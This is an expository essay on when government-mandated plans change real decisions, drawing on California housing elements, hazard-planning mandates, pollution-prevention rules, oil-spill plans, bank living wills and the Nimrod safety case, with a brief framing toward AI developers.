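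Larger allocations make gaming harder even if reviewers are no better at spotting bad sites. A built-up city may have enough car parks and old shops to make a claim of 300 homes look plausible, but it will run out of them long before it reaches 3,000 and will then have to rezone.

Cities must also show that each site could realistically be developed, using evidence such as existing leases and the history of similar properties. A city that plans to put more than half of its lower-income homes on land already in use must find, based on evidence, that the current use is likely to end during the planning period. Cities submit their inventories as spreadsheets in a standard format, which makes them much easier to check.

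The state's 2020 guidance still left a loophole for vacant land. It asked cities to discount sites with existing buildings according to how likely they were to be developed, but let them treat vacant land as certain to become housing if they counted only the minimum number of homes allowed there. In the Bay Area, developers were on course to build on only 10 percent of vacant sites.

Since 2018 the housing department has been able to withdraw its approval from a city that doesn't carry out its plan, and to refer the city to the attorney general. This strengthened the department's power to reject plans, because losing approval had become expensive. Courts can fine a city up to $600,000 a month, according to the Town of Fairfax's *What happens if a city does not adopt a housing element*, and the state can collect the money by withholding funds. A city that is more than a year late with its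 plan can't get approval until it finishes its rezoning. A law in force since 2025 makes clear that only the department can decide whether a plan complies, so cities can't certify their own.

The "builder's remedy" may worry cities more than the fines do. CoStar's *People can't move into a permit* describes it as a provision that gives developers leverage over the zoning codes of cities without an approved plan. A city that limits buildings to three storeys can normally refuse a ten-storey block for breaking its zoning rules. Without an approved plan, it mostly can't refuse on that ground if the block includes enough affordable homes. The old threat of suspended permits suited cities that wanted no construction, but the builder's remedy could bring them more construction than an honest plan would have, in places they didn't choose.

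### What changed in the sixth cycle

Cities committed to far more rezoning in the sixth cycle. Monkkonen and colleagues examined the first 93 plans that the state approved in Southern California for that cycle. Those cities had committed to rezone land for more than 500,000 homes, about half of them in Los Angeles. About two-thirds of the 93 promised some rezoning, and those whose allocations had risen most tended to rezone more. Cities with more homeowners or more white residents did not systematically rezone less.

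The total is somewhat inflated because a site that went from 7 permitted homes to 15 counted as 15 rezoned homes. But most rezoned sites seem to have had no housing zoning before, and the inflation is too small to explain the gap between 35,430 and 500,000. More seriously, the study covered only cities that already had approval. Cities with the largest increases were less likely to have it, so the study may have missed the most resistant ones. Still, rezoning is the kind of specific decision lawmakers wanted, and cities did much more of it when the law was strong than when it was weak. The sixth-cycle plans therefore come much closer to passing the counterfactual test.

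Approval also became much slower. The California State Auditor (2026) found that the median time from first draft to approval rose from 171 days to 387. Its figures also show that, among places that eventually adopted an approved plan, 81 percent did so by their second draft in the fifth cycle, but only 22 percent did in the sixth. By November 2024, 128 of 539 cities and counties still had no approved plan, compared with 14 for the previous cycle. The California Department of Housing and Community Development has since put compliance at 90 percent (*CA State Auditor Finds HCD Meets Deadlines*).

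Some of the delay came from reviewers refusing weak plans and some from cities resisting, but the state was partly to blame. The department didn't publish full guidance on two major changes in the law until after some cities' deadlines had passed. Eight of the ten local governments that the auditor interviewed said they couldn't tell from the department's letters alone how to fix their plans.

In October 2025 Governor Newsom vetoed a bill that would have made the department supply the analysis or wording needed to fix each fault, saying it would shift responsibility for planning from cities to the state. Legislators have proposed much the same duty again (California Legislature, 2026). This duty would help small cities with few planners, but it could also lead cities to paste in whatever text the reviewer supplies, as some California school districts may have done with goals from their county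 offices.

The Davis Vanguard's *Why It's Too Soon to Declare California's Housing Laws a Failure* (2025), an opinion piece from a local news site, describes how the state made Davis revise its housing plan several times. It argues that the builder's remedy mattered less there than the chance that the state would act against Measure J, the city's signature land-use law. This is one commentator's account, but it suggests that the most effective penalty may vary by city.

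In July 2026 the attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued five other cities for not adopting plans that met state requirements, according to CBS News' *California sues Turlock, 4 other cities over alleged failure to comply* (2026). Wagner (2026), in *In failing to plan for new housing*, reports on the state's case against Costa Mesa, in Orange County. Plans in that region were due in October 2021, so a city could go more than four years without an approved plan before the state sued.

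Gaming may also be moving to other housing laws. California recently required cities to allow taller buildings near major public transport stops. *Three California cities sued over transit housing law defiance* (Once, 2026) reports that a nonprofit backed by the state's estate agents sued three cities in August 2026, alleging that each was trying to subvert the new law. The same month, California YIMBY's newsletter, *The Homework* (2026), carried a headline about Bonta criticising Menlo Park over the denial of a builder's remedy project. If a city can refuse such projects and wait to be sued, the remedy is weaker in practice than in law.

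### Approved plans, but few new homes

The reforms have not yet produced nearly as many homes as the plans call for. Christopher (2026), in *Almost nowhere in California is building enough housing. Here's why*, found that most cities and counties now had approved plans, but fewer than a third were on track to permit enough market-rate homes. Only 32 were on track to permit enough homes for the poorest households. The targets add up to about 312,500 homes a year, but the state was still building only a little over 100,000.

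Cities object that unbuilt homes aren't their fault. "Cities cannot require developers to develop," said Jason Rhine, a lobbyist for the League of California Cities. Interest rates, construction costs and land prices may matter far more than anything in a city's plan, and the cheapest homes generally need public subsidies that have largely run out. For example, halfway through its planning cycle, Irvine had permitted more than 6,000 of the 8,671 market-rate homes it had to plan for, but just 9 percent of the very low-income ones.

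Campaigners for more housing reply that cities still control fees, zoning and permits. An Urban Institute study of rezoning in New York and Philadelphia, summarised by California YIMBY, provides some evidence for their view. In Gowanus, a former industrial area of Brooklyn, rezoning in 2021 led to an estimated 5,400 additional homes within four years. But the study also found that rezoning wasn't always enough, and demand in Gowanus was already strong.

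California's housing plans force cities to rezone, which undercuts the objection that zoning matters and plans don't. A stronger objection is that high interest rates could keep developers away from land that a city had rezoned in good faith. A shortage of new homes therefore doesn't show that the city's plan was a ritual, but it doesn't show that the plan helped either. Cities have up to three years to rezone and developers need more time to build, so the rezoning may have its main effect later, if borrowing becomes cheaper.

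California now penalizes cities that permit too few homes. Halfway through a cycle, a city or county that has permitted less than half of its target for market-rate or lower-income homes must fast-track most apartment projects that meet certain conditions on affordability and wages. Of the 212 Southern California cities and counties that reached this point in 2026, 208 fell short. The penalty therefore applies almost equally to cities that gamed their plans and cities that rezoned honestly in a bad market. To tell them apart, the state could check how many of each city's listed sites developers have built on. That should be easier than it was for Kapur and colleagues, because cities must now include each plot's reference number in their yearly housing reports.

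## What kept required government planning substantive

California's housing plans began to change cities' decisions once the state could reject a weak plan with serious consequences for the city. But that is one kind of plan in one state, and lawmakers changed several things at once. Local land-use plans allow a wider comparison, because some American states require them and others let each town decide.

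### States with and without a planning requirement

The best-known studies concern land that floods, slides or lies near an earthquake fault. May and Deyle (1998) explain in *Governing Land Use in Hazardous Areas with a Patchwork System* why towns tend to allow building there. The land is often valuable, officials who have never lived through a disaster discount the risk, and federal aid pays for part of the damage. By the late 1990s more than a dozen states required local governments to write comprehensive land-use plans, and some of those states told them to cover natural hazards.

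In the 1990s researchers from six universities compared local governments in five states, some of which mandated local planning. Tallmadge (1998) summarises their results in *Annotated Bibliography of Selected Research*. Philip Berke and Steven French (1994) used data from 139 communities and found that state mandates improved local plans for reducing hazards, though some mandates worked better than others. Berke and other colleagues later found that mandates also produced plans in communities that would otherwise have had none. In states without mandates, plan quality varied widely and some communities lagged far behind, so mandates may have helped most in the places least inclined to plan.

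A better document can still be a ritual, so what the communities did next matters more. Burby and Dalton (1994), in *Plans Can Matter!*, examined 176 local governments in five states and found that planning led many communities to adopt zoning and other rules that limited building on dangerous land. Without a state mandate that required both a plan and attention to hazards, a number of local governments ignored the opportunity. These findings are much better evidence than a score for the plan's contents, because a zoning rule is the kind of decision that lawmakers wanted to influence.

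Raymond Burby and Peter May's *Making Governments Plan* (1997) used data from more than 150 cities and counties. Where states required plans and followed through, local plans rested on better facts, stated their goals more clearly and proposed stronger policies. The effect depended on how well the state had written its law, how much money it provided and how committed its officials were to working with local governments. May and Deyle still call the research "sobering" because the mandates produced marginal rather than widespread changes. The cities and counties were also in only five states, so a peculiarity of one state could look like an effect of its law.

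It is harder to show that the plans reduced damage. Claims Journal (2002) reports Burby's comparison of insured losses to homes from 226 disasters between 1994 and 2000. Losses averaged $92 per person in states that didn't require hazard plans and $64 in states that did, a difference of about 30 percent. But states differ in their weather and house prices. In a 2005 analysis that accounted for other differences, Burby estimated that national losses would have been 0.52 percent lower if every state had required comprehensive plans, and another 0.47 percent lower if the plans had to consider hazards. Together, these requirements would have saved about $213 million, give or take $98 million. That is only about 1 percent of losses, so most of the 30 percent difference probably had other causes.

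A small effect over seven years is not surprising, because land-use plans do little for buildings that already exist. Suppose a town grows by 1 percent a year and its plan keeps every new house off the floodplain. After seven years, about 93 percent of its houses will predate the plan. The research is also limited. In a dissertation on flood losses in Florida, Kang noted that few researchers had tested whether better plans led to less damage.

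### Compliance in Florida and North Carolina

Florida had required all 467 of its local governments to plan since 1975, but the state neither funded the system adequately nor wrote a state plan to guide local ones. A much stronger law in 1985 let the state threaten local governments with sanctions for missing deadlines and make them revise unacceptable plans. May and Deyle credit Florida's success to these powers and to the effort state officials put into using them.

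In a 1998 journal article, Robert Deyle and Richard Smith checked local plans against the state's hazard requirements and found that compliance varied substantially. Which requirements local governments met depended heavily on how the state agency chose to apply the law, and the agency tolerated wide variation on most of them. Local officials could learn which requirements mattered to the agency from what it sent back.

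Strict enforcement also had drawbacks. May and Deyle warn that it can encourage a "cookie-cutter" mentality, in which local governments meet the state's deadlines and procedures but neglect the substance. It can also hold back local governments with better ideas of their own. New Zealand and the Australian state of New South Wales took a more cooperative approach, and local governments there felt more ownership of their programmes. But some were reluctant to take part or follow the process, and the resulting gaps were hard to close.

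In the mid-1990s, all 20 of North Carolina's coastal counties and 72 municipalities there were preparing plans under a state mandate. *More and Better Local Planning* (Norton 2005) found that the plans met the mandate but gave officials little guidance on decisions about land. The state had asked local governments to balance the environment against the economy, but on the environmental side, most did little more than endorse the state's minimum rules for protecting coastal resources. Those rules already applied, so endorsing them added no new commitments.

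In September 1998 the state's coastal commission suspended land-use planning in the coastal counties, partly because environmental groups had complained, and then set up a task force to rewrite the requirements. Bierly, writing before the task force finished, expected trouble if local governments saw the new rules as more intrusive. According to North Carolina Sea Grant, the revised guidelines simplified the process and offered more technical and financial help. They also gave local governments more flexibility, which could lead to plans that officials want to use or make it easier to get a weak plan approved.

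A mandate may also make a plan less engaging to read. *The Effect of Mandated Planning on Plan Quality* (Bunnell and Jepson, 2011) compares 20 local plans from states with mandates to 20 from states without. It argues that a good plan has to persuade people to act, and that a mandate can make this harder. The sample is small, but the argument fits the California school plans, which had to serve both the county office and parents.

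### Organisations that choose to plan

*Does Strategic Planning Improve Organizational Performance?* (2019), by George, Monster and Walker, combined 87 correlations between planning and performance from 31 studies of companies and public bodies. The average was 0.229, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If planning and performance both follow a bell curve, about 57 percent of organisations that plan more than average also perform better than average, compared with 43 percent of those that plan less.

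Monster and Walker conclude that strategic planning should be a standard part of management and that their results support public-sector reforms built around it. TU Dresden's *Does corporate planning pay off?* (2023) describes a larger analysis of 183 samples, which also found a positive relationship whose strength depended on the organisation's circumstances.

The average may not apply to mandated plans, because the analysis didn't separate organisations that chose to plan from those that had to. A director who chooses to plan in order to solve a problem has a reason to use the plan. Monster and Walker acknowledge that planning may work less well when organisations adopt it under pressure, to look legitimate. They also left urban planning out of their search. The figures are correlations, so part of the relationship may exist because successful organisations have more time to plan.

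The studies also measured performance in ways that favour planning. Most took their information about planning and performance from a single source, typically a survey, so an enthusiastic manager could rate both highly. The estimated relationship between formal planning and performance in American companies falls from about 0.42 with single-source data to about 0.25 with data from several sources. The relationship was strongest when performance meant achieving the organisation's own goals. An organisation could score well on that measure by setting easy goals, such as the American nursing home's aim of keeping food out of a resident's purse three days a week. Two tests of whether journals had favoured positive findings gave conflicting results.

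Newer work on European municipalities addresses the question more directly. In Flanders, a reform called the Policy and Management Cycle made strategic planning part of local government. According to Monster and Walker, a 2018 study by George and colleagues found that creative people did well in the planning process and championed the resulting plan. That may help a municipality choose its planners, but people can be committed to a plan that changes no decisions. Åge Johnsen's research on Norwegian municipalities used objective figures on production and efficiency alongside survey answers, a check that most studies in this field lack.

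### Seven features of substantive plans

Seven features recur in the cases where required plans affected decisions:

1. a reader with rejection power, meaning the legal authority to refuse a plan, with consequences for its author;
2. a consequence tied to a decision the author cares about;
3. commitments that an outsider can check;
4. regular review in person;
5. data from outside the organisation;
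6. staff and money for planning;
7. few enough required plans for people to take each one seriously.

The best evidence that giving reviewers the power to reject plans keeps planning substantive comes from Florida after 1985 and California's recent housing plans. Reviewers also need clear standards for judging plans. From 1988, states had to write hazard plans to qualify for federal disaster grants, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency considered those plans when it assessed applications. But the programme lacked clear planning standards, and critics found that the plans failed to set priorities or connect their goals to the dangers each state faced. Florida's written criteria required each local plan to include policies to guide future decisions and procedures for evaluating whether the plan was being carried out, according to a Florida Senate bill analysis.

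A reviewer with real power also makes enemies and can lose that power. Around the start of the 2010s, Florida's legislature removed much of the state's control over local planning. Stroud (2019) writes that supporters cited the economic downturn to justify the change, but that it had ideological foundations. The department that had reviewed the plans no longer exists. *Land Use Planning*, from the Mercatus Center, a research group that favours free markets, reports that many local governments still enforce their plans. This suggests that some of the planning had become a habit, although Florida law still required local plans after the state stopped reviewing them so closely.

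The consequence of a bad plan matters most when it affects something the planner wants. This is why the builder's remedy worries Californian cities. Federal flood insurance is an older example. In 1973 Congress made disaster aid and flood insurance conditional on a community adopting certain building rules, and by 1978 more than 85 percent of local governments with designated flood areas had joined the programme.

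Withholding money does little, though, if it is available elsewhere. In 1982 Congress stopped subsidising roads, sewers and flood insurance for new development on certain coastal barrier islands. This protected the federal budget but had limited success in deterring construction. Private investors kept paying for expensive projects such as blocks of flats, and states could replace some of the federal money.

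A commitment is checkable if it would pass the breach test. An inspector can enforce California's ban on buildings for human occupancy within 50 feet of a defined earthquake fault by measuring the distance. But precise rules can draw attention to the wrong thing. The federal flood programme concentrated on construction standards, such as raising the living areas of houses above the expected flood level, and mostly didn't address whether anyone should build on floodplains. May and Deyle argue that the programme encouraged more building there, and so increased the potential damage from rarer and more severe floods.

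The main evidence for regular in-person review comes from the quarterly reviews that the 2010 federal reform introduced. A 1983 study of earthquake policy in Washington and Missouri also found more policy activity where the people concerned dealt with each other more often, though they may have met more often because they already had a policy to discuss. How useful meetings are also depends on who runs them. If the person in charge only wants to get the meeting over with, staff will bring slides that raise no questions. Leaders who don't want the meetings may skip them, as some federal agencies did in 2025.

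With outside data, a plan's author can't choose all the evidence. The data can come in at the start, as when California's geologists map the areas at risk from landslides and shaking. A town that would prefer to overlook an unstable hillside then has to explain why its plan ignores the state's map. Outside data can also be used later to check the results, as building permits were for the housing plans. But those results often reflect luck as well as planning, since a hurricane can wreck a well-planned town and a badly planned one can go ten years without a flood.

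Money helps get plans written. Over 14 years the federal government put $696 million into a voluntary coastal planning programme, and 29 states joined. The six river basin commissions created under a 1965 law never received adequate resources, and critics found their plans too general. But most of the states that took the coastal money put goals such as public access ahead of natural hazards. May and Deyle also find that officials' willingness to act usually matters more than their staff or expertise, at least in larger places. A city that doesn't want to restrict building can use a bigger planning department to justify not doing so.

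The case for having fewer plans rests mainly on England's experience. By the early 2000s, English councils had to produce dozens of plans and strategies for different parts of central government. In its December 2001 white paper, *Strong Local Leadership*, the government promised to cut the number. It later excused the highest-rated councils from many of these requirements and replaced several plans for children's services with one. Having fewer plans gives staff more time for each. A team with 800 working days a year can spend 20 days on each of 40 plans, or 80 days on each of ten.

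England's reform shows that ministers accepted there was a problem, but not that the remaining plans improved. It came in alongside new inspections and ratings, so its effect is hard to isolate. Excusing the highest-rated councils also left more of the paperwork with the councils least able to do it well. A government can cut the number of plans by combining them into one as unwieldy as California's school plan.

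### Did the law cause the better planning?

One objection to this evidence is that places that plan well may differ from other places in ways unrelated to the law. May and Deyle report that a town's willingness to reduce risks depends more on local politics and resources than on how much danger it faces. May found in 1994 that state legislatures write tougher laws where policymakers agree that a hazard is serious, and towns in those states might have planned better without them. For example, more local governments took steps against earthquakes in California than in Washington, but California had had more notable earthquakes as well as more mandates.

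Two kinds of evidence partly counter the objection that stronger mandates merely marked the states with more committed planners. First, Linda Dalton and Burby found that local planning agencies' commitment and capacity did not vary with the strength of the state's mandate. Second, the same organisations behaved differently after the law changed. Florida's local governments planned more seriously under the 1985 law than under the 1975 one, and Californian cities promised far more rezoning after the state strengthened its housing law.

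Before-and-after comparisons can mislead too, because other things change over the same period. Monster and Walker recommend comparing the change after a reform with the change in similar organisations that had no reform. If plans improve by 20 points in a state with a new law and by 12 points in a similar state without one, the law's estimated effect is eight points. Strong mandates seem likely to change some decisions, but few studies of required plans have made this kind of comparison, so nobody can say with much confidence how many.

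### Reviewers can become ritualists

The other objection is that review may become a ritual too. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power made this argument about the spread of auditing through British public life. Auditors can't observe everything a hospital or university does, so they check its systems of control instead: whether it has a procedure, whether someone signs the form, and whether the files are complete. The organisation then builds systems that are easy to audit.

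Power describes two ways auditing can go wrong. An organisation may assign a few people to satisfy the auditors while everyone else works as before, which is a form of decoupling. Or the audit may reshape the work, so that staff do what can be documented rather than what helps. When a scandal shows that the auditors missed something important, the usual response is to order more audits. Power illustrates this pattern but does not measure how often it occurs.

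In 1999 Florida's planning department reviewed about 12,000 local plan changes, or about 48 every working day. That workload gives reviewers a strong reason to check only for the required headings.

Reviewing required plans doesn't have to become a ritual. California's housing department reviewed cities' plans more strictly after lawmakers gave it more demanding standards and stronger powers. A high rejection rate doesn't prove that review is useful, because reviewers can reject plans over trivial faults. The better evidence from California is that cities promised more rezoning.

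Governments can also check the reviewers by having someone else examine a few of the plans they approved. California's state auditor did this with school plans that county offices had approved, and found vague goals that a check of the offices' procedures would have missed.

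## Plans that companies are required to write

Public bodies wrote most of the plans discussed so far, but AI developers are companies that compete for customers and can be sued. Governments have also required chemical plants, oil companies and banks to write plans for controlling the risks they create. Some of those plans led to less pollution or safer banks, and others were useless in a disaster.

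### Why regulators let companies plan for themselves

A regulator can tell a company which equipment to use, set a result that it must achieve, or require it to analyse its own risks and write a plan for controlling them. The third approach is called management-based regulation. For example, a food regulator could specify how a meat plant must chill its carcasses, or limit salmonella in the finished meat. Or it could require the plant to work out where its meat might become contaminated, set its own limits at each of those points, and record whether it stays within them. The US Department of Agriculture has required such plans from meat and poultry plants since the late 1990s.

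*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) explains when it makes sense to require companies to write their own plans. Rules about equipment work best when companies are similar and their technology is stable, and rules about results work best when the government can measure the results cheaply. Neither condition holds for chemical accidents, because more than 15,000 very different American facilities had to plan for them, and accidents are so rare that a plant with a clean ten-year record may just have been lucky. The people who run a plant usually know more than any inspector about what could go wrong there, so it is reasonable to make them do the analysis. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) recommends the same approach for AI because the technology is varied and changes fast.

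The weakness of this approach is that a company may not want to find its own hazards. Coglianese and Lazer show why with a simple calculation. Suppose a company sees a 10 percent chance that planning will reveal a change worth $1 million to it. The expected gain is 0.10 × $1 million, or $100,000, so the company will plan voluntarily if planning costs less than that. Now suppose there is also a 10 percent chance that planning will reveal a hazard that the regulator would make it spend $2 million to fix, with no benefit to the company. The expected result is then:

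(0.10 × $1 million) − (0.10 × $2 million) = −$100,000

The company would now rather not plan at all. If the law requires a plan, the company has a reason to leave out anything expensive. A law that makes companies carry out their plans can therefore make the plans worse, unless the regulator can tell when a company has left something out.

Regulators often can't judge whether a company's plan is good. In 2000 and 2001 the Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth and found significant violations of the planning rules in 44. In 42 of them, the company's analysis of its hazards was incomplete. The department had inspectors at every plant it regulated, but they could generally judge only whether a plant was following its plan, not whether the plan was any good. Officials in two large inspection offices estimated that reviewing all the plans in their areas would take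 up to five more years.

Yet the meat seems to have become safer. After the rules took effect, salmonella became roughly 10 to 60 percent less common, depending on the product. Even plants with incomplete analyses may have cleaned their equipment more often. But the department introduced its own tests for salmonella and E. coli at the same time, so the planning may not explain much of the decline.

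### Pollution-prevention plans

Pollution-reduction plans offer a better test, because some American states required them and others didn't. Massachusetts, for instance, made companies that used large quantities of toxic chemicals work out where the chemicals went and look for ways to use less. A state-authorised planner had to certify each plan. But companies didn't have to carry out their plans, and the public couldn't read them.

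The law gave companies a reason to treat planning as more than a ritual, because it relied on them finding changes that would save them money, such as reusing a solvent they had been throwing away. A manager might never have looked for such savings, because the search takes time and may turn up nothing. Once the law had forced a company to pay for the search, the company would often want to make the change anyway. In one survey that Coglianese and Lazer cite, about 80 percent of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified.

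*Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) tested whether such laws reduced pollution. Fourteen states adopted them in the 1990s. Bennear followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants across the country and compared changes in toxic releases at plants covered by the laws with changes at other plants. Studies of government planning rarely make this kind of comparison. Releases fell further at the plants that had to plan, and those plants were also more likely to take steps to create less waste in the first place. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, report that releases fell by nearly 60,000 pounds more than at comparable facilities.

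The study is sometimes cited as showing that the effect faded after about six years. That claim is best treated as unconfirmed, because it does not appear in the study's abstract, in Coglianese and Nash's account, or in *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure* (Stavins and Miller 2004), which summarizes the research for the agency that funded it. A fade would be plausible, since a company will probably find its cheapest reductions first, but it would not necessarily mean that the benefit had disappeared. Suppose a plant releases 100,000 pounds a year, and its first plan leads it to replace a solvent, which cuts releases to 70,000. If later plans lead to no further cuts, the plant still releases 30,000 pounds a year less than before. The later plans may be rituals even though the requirement has done a lot of good.

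Bennear's estimate relies on companies' reports of their own releases, which were required only if a company used more than a certain amount of a chemical. Suppose the threshold is 10,000 pounds, and a plant reduces its use from 10,500 pounds to 9,900. Its actual releases hardly change, but its reported releases drop to zero. According to Stavins and Miller, up to 40 percent of the reported decline in Massachusetts may have come from plants falling below thresholds. Plants in other states could drop out of the federal data in the same way, so the problem affects both sides of Bennear's comparison. It would exaggerate the benefit of planning only if companies that had to plan were more likely than others to fall below the threshold. They may have been, since doing so could also free them from writing a plan.

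Even with these doubts, the pollution plans come closer to passing the counterfactual test than most of the government plans. They had substance from the start because companies could save money by following them, but this also limited what they could achieve. Participants at a conference that Coglianese and Nash describe thought the largest environmental improvements required big investments or a change of business strategy, and doubted that a planning requirement alone would lead companies to make them. *Flexible Environmental Regulation*, a later review by Bennear and Coglianese, concludes that flexible rules in general sometimes work, to some degree.

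### Oil-spill plans in the Gulf of Mexico

An oil company gains much less from planning for a huge spill, which it expects never to happen. Lee Clarke's book *Mission Improbable* (1999), which introduced the idea of fantasy documents, examines plans for oil spills, nuclear war and the evacuation of Long Island after an accident at a nuclear power station. Clarke argues that organisations write such plans when outsiders demand assurance about a disaster that nobody knows how to manage. The planners have little relevant experience, so they treat the disaster as a larger version of something familiar. For example, crews can clean up a small spill in a harbour, so a planner may assume that enough boats could clean up an enormous one at sea. But crews have rarely recovered more than a small part of a large spill in open water.

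Clarke argues that a fantasy document is useful for persuading people, whether or not its writers believe it. In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. The companies that ran the oil terminal had a plan to get equipment to a spill within about five hours. The equipment took more than ten, partly because the barge meant to carry it was out of service. Congress responded in 1990 by requiring companies to plan for a worst-case spill.

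Twenty years later, on 20 April 2010, a blowout destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven workers died, and oil flowed from BP's well for almost three months. A congressional committee asked the five largest oil companies for their spill plans, all of which ran to at least 500 pages. The committee chairman's *Opening Statement of Rep. Henry A. Waxman* (2010) reports that one contractor had written all five plans and called them "cookie cutter" documents. It adds that four of them discussed how to protect walruses, which don't live in the Gulf. The Washington Spectator's *Two Congressmen One Chair* describes the plans as 90 percent identical. *Waxman, Markey, Stupak Question Oil Companies on Spill Response Plans* (Office of Ed Markey, 2010) records that they also gave emergency contact details for experts who had died long before.

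The mention of walruses is good evidence that nobody at four companies had read the plans carefully, but it did no harm during the spill. The claims about capacity were more serious. BP had stated that it could handle a spill of 250,000 barrels a day, roughly four times the highest estimate of the flow at the time of the hearing. The federal government later estimated that skimming boats recovered about 3 percent of the oil. To stop a blowout on the seabed, BP, ExxonMobil, Chevron and ConocoPhillips had all promised, in the same words, to "assemble a team of technical experts". That promise is almost impossible to break, since any company would call its experts after a blowout.

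All five companies were also relying on the same emergency contractor and the same 22,000 gallons of dispersant, a chemical that breaks up oil, stored in a Mississippi town. Sharing makes sense because two huge spills rarely happen at once, but this stock would have covered little more than 1 percent of the about 1.8 million gallons BP eventually used on a single spill. BP was able to buy more elsewhere.

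Waxman was a critic of the industry, and the committee looked for embarrassing examples. But the companies offered little defence. According to the Office of Ed Markey (2010), they admitted at the hearing that the plans were an embarrassment.

Because of the plans, companies kept contractors and some equipment ready. But the parts about a deep-water blowout seem to have been empty from the start rather than to have decayed. No one had designed and built the equipment needed to stop one quickly, and the federal agency that approved the plans hadn't insisted on it. The contractor had every reason to sell the same text five times. A company with a better plan would have had to spend far more, and would have benefited only in a disaster.

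In response to the Deepwater Horizon spill, ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell committed $1 billion in July 2010 to a shared system for capping and containing deep-water blowouts. Regulators then began asking companies to show they had access to such equipment before drilling in deep water. An inspector can check whether a capping device exists, which is a far better test than checking whether a plan has a chapter on blowouts.

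### Living wills for banks

Bank failures are also rare and expensive, but banks' plans improved without another disaster. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt in September 2008, panic spread through the financial system, and governments rescued other banks with public money. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires large banks in the United States to write resolution plans, usually known as living wills, which explain how a bank could go through bankruptcy quickly without a rescue and without bringing down other banks.

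The Federal Reserve, which supervises the banks' parent companies, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, review the plans. A bank must fix its plan only if both regulators find that it is "not credible" or would not allow an orderly bankruptcy. If the bank fails to do so, they can jointly make it hold more capital or stop it from expanding. After two more years, they can jointly force it to sell parts of its business.

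In August 2014 the FDIC judged that the plans of 11 large banks were not credible. The Federal Reserve agreed that the plans had serious faults but did not join that finding, so the regulators could not impose the penalties. Both regulators criticised the banks for making unrealistic assumptions about how customers, trading partners and foreign authorities would behave in a crisis, and for failing to make, or even identify, the changes that would make them easier to wind down. At this stage most of the plans described an orderly failure that depended on everyone else staying calm, which made them similar to the oil companies' plans.

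In April 2016, the regulators jointly rejected the plans of Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorgan Chase, State Street and Wells Fargo, and gave them until October to fix specific faults. Only Wells Fargo failed to do so, and in December the regulators barred it from setting up new international banking units or buying companies outside banking. They lifted the restrictions in April 2017, after it submitted a better plan.

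The banks had meanwhile changed a good deal more than their documents:

- They estimated how much cash each important subsidiary would need in a crisis, and kept it there or within easy reach.
- Parent companies signed contracts to support their subsidiaries before filing for bankruptcy themselves.
- Some banks closed or merged subsidiaries, and moved shared services such as computing into units that could keep running if the parent failed.
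- In November 2014, 18 large international banks agreed to changes in their derivatives contracts, which are bets on prices and interest rates. Under the new terms, trading partners would have to wait before cancelling contracts with a failing bank. Mass cancellations had made Lehman's collapse worse.

Lawmakers wanted to influence decisions like these. Banks would probably have made some of them anyway, because other post-crisis rules also made them hold more capital and cash. But those rules don't easily explain why a bank rewrote its support contracts a few months after regulators rejected its plan. The living wills started weak and gained substance, probably because reviewers gave detailed criticism, made banks try again, and eventually showed that they would punish a bank that fell short.

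None of this proves that a plan would work in a real crisis. In March 2023 customers were rapidly withdrawing money from Credit Suisse, one of the 11 banks whose American plans the FDIC had rejected in 2014. Because the bank was Swiss, its fate depended mainly on Swiss rules, which required it to plan how to keep its essential Swiss services running, while the Swiss regulator wrote the plan for winding down or restructuring the whole group. The authorities used neither plan. On 19 March they arranged for UBS, a rival bank, to buy Credit Suisse for 3 billion Swiss francs, and the government agreed to cover up to 9 billion francs of UBS's losses on certain assets.

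The Swiss finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, said afterwards that the authorities could legally have followed the plan, but that the economic damage would have been considerable. On this view, Credit Suisse's plan was a fantasy document, since the officials who would have had to use it didn't dare to. But the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, concluded in its review of the 2023 bank failures that resolution would have been a workable alternative for Credit Suisse, though it also identified legal and practical obstacles, including how American securities law would apply.

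Planning did give the authorities more options than they had in 2008. Credit Suisse had moved its Swiss business into a separate subsidiary in 2016, partly to meet the planning rules. It had also issued bonds that regulators could wipe out in a crisis, and they cancelled about 16 billion francs of these as part of the sale. The requirements had therefore changed what the bank did years before anyone needed the plan. But they failed in their main purpose, which was to let a large bank fail without public support. A plan that gets a company to prepare is valuable, but during a panic officials may still prefer an improvised rescue to a procedure that nobody has tried on a bank of that size.

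### The Nimrod safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For an oil platform, it might list every way a gas leak could start, show how the equipment would detect and contain it, and cite tests of that equipment. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore platforms after the Piper Alpha explosion killed 167 people in 1988. A platform couldn't operate until the safety regulator had accepted its case.

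Britain's armed forces also adopted safety cases. On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod, a type of patrol aircraft in service since 1969, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot pipe. Over the decades, engineers had made such a fire more likely by adding a cooling system with its own hot-air pipes and then equipment for refuelling in flight.

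BAE Systems had prepared the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005. The government asked the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that it had missed the key dangers and that doing it properly would have been the best chance to prevent the accident.

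Haddon-Cave found that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they saw their work as documenting its safety rather than looking for dangers. At a meeting in August 2004, BAE Systems gave the ministry the impression that it had finished the job. It did not mention that it had left more than 40 percent of the hazards "open" and more than 30 percent "unclassified". QinetiQ, the ministry's independent adviser, sent someone who hadn't read the reports, and later supported the safety case. In November that year a hot-air pipe burst on another Nimrod, but this didn't prompt anyone to reconsider the safety case.

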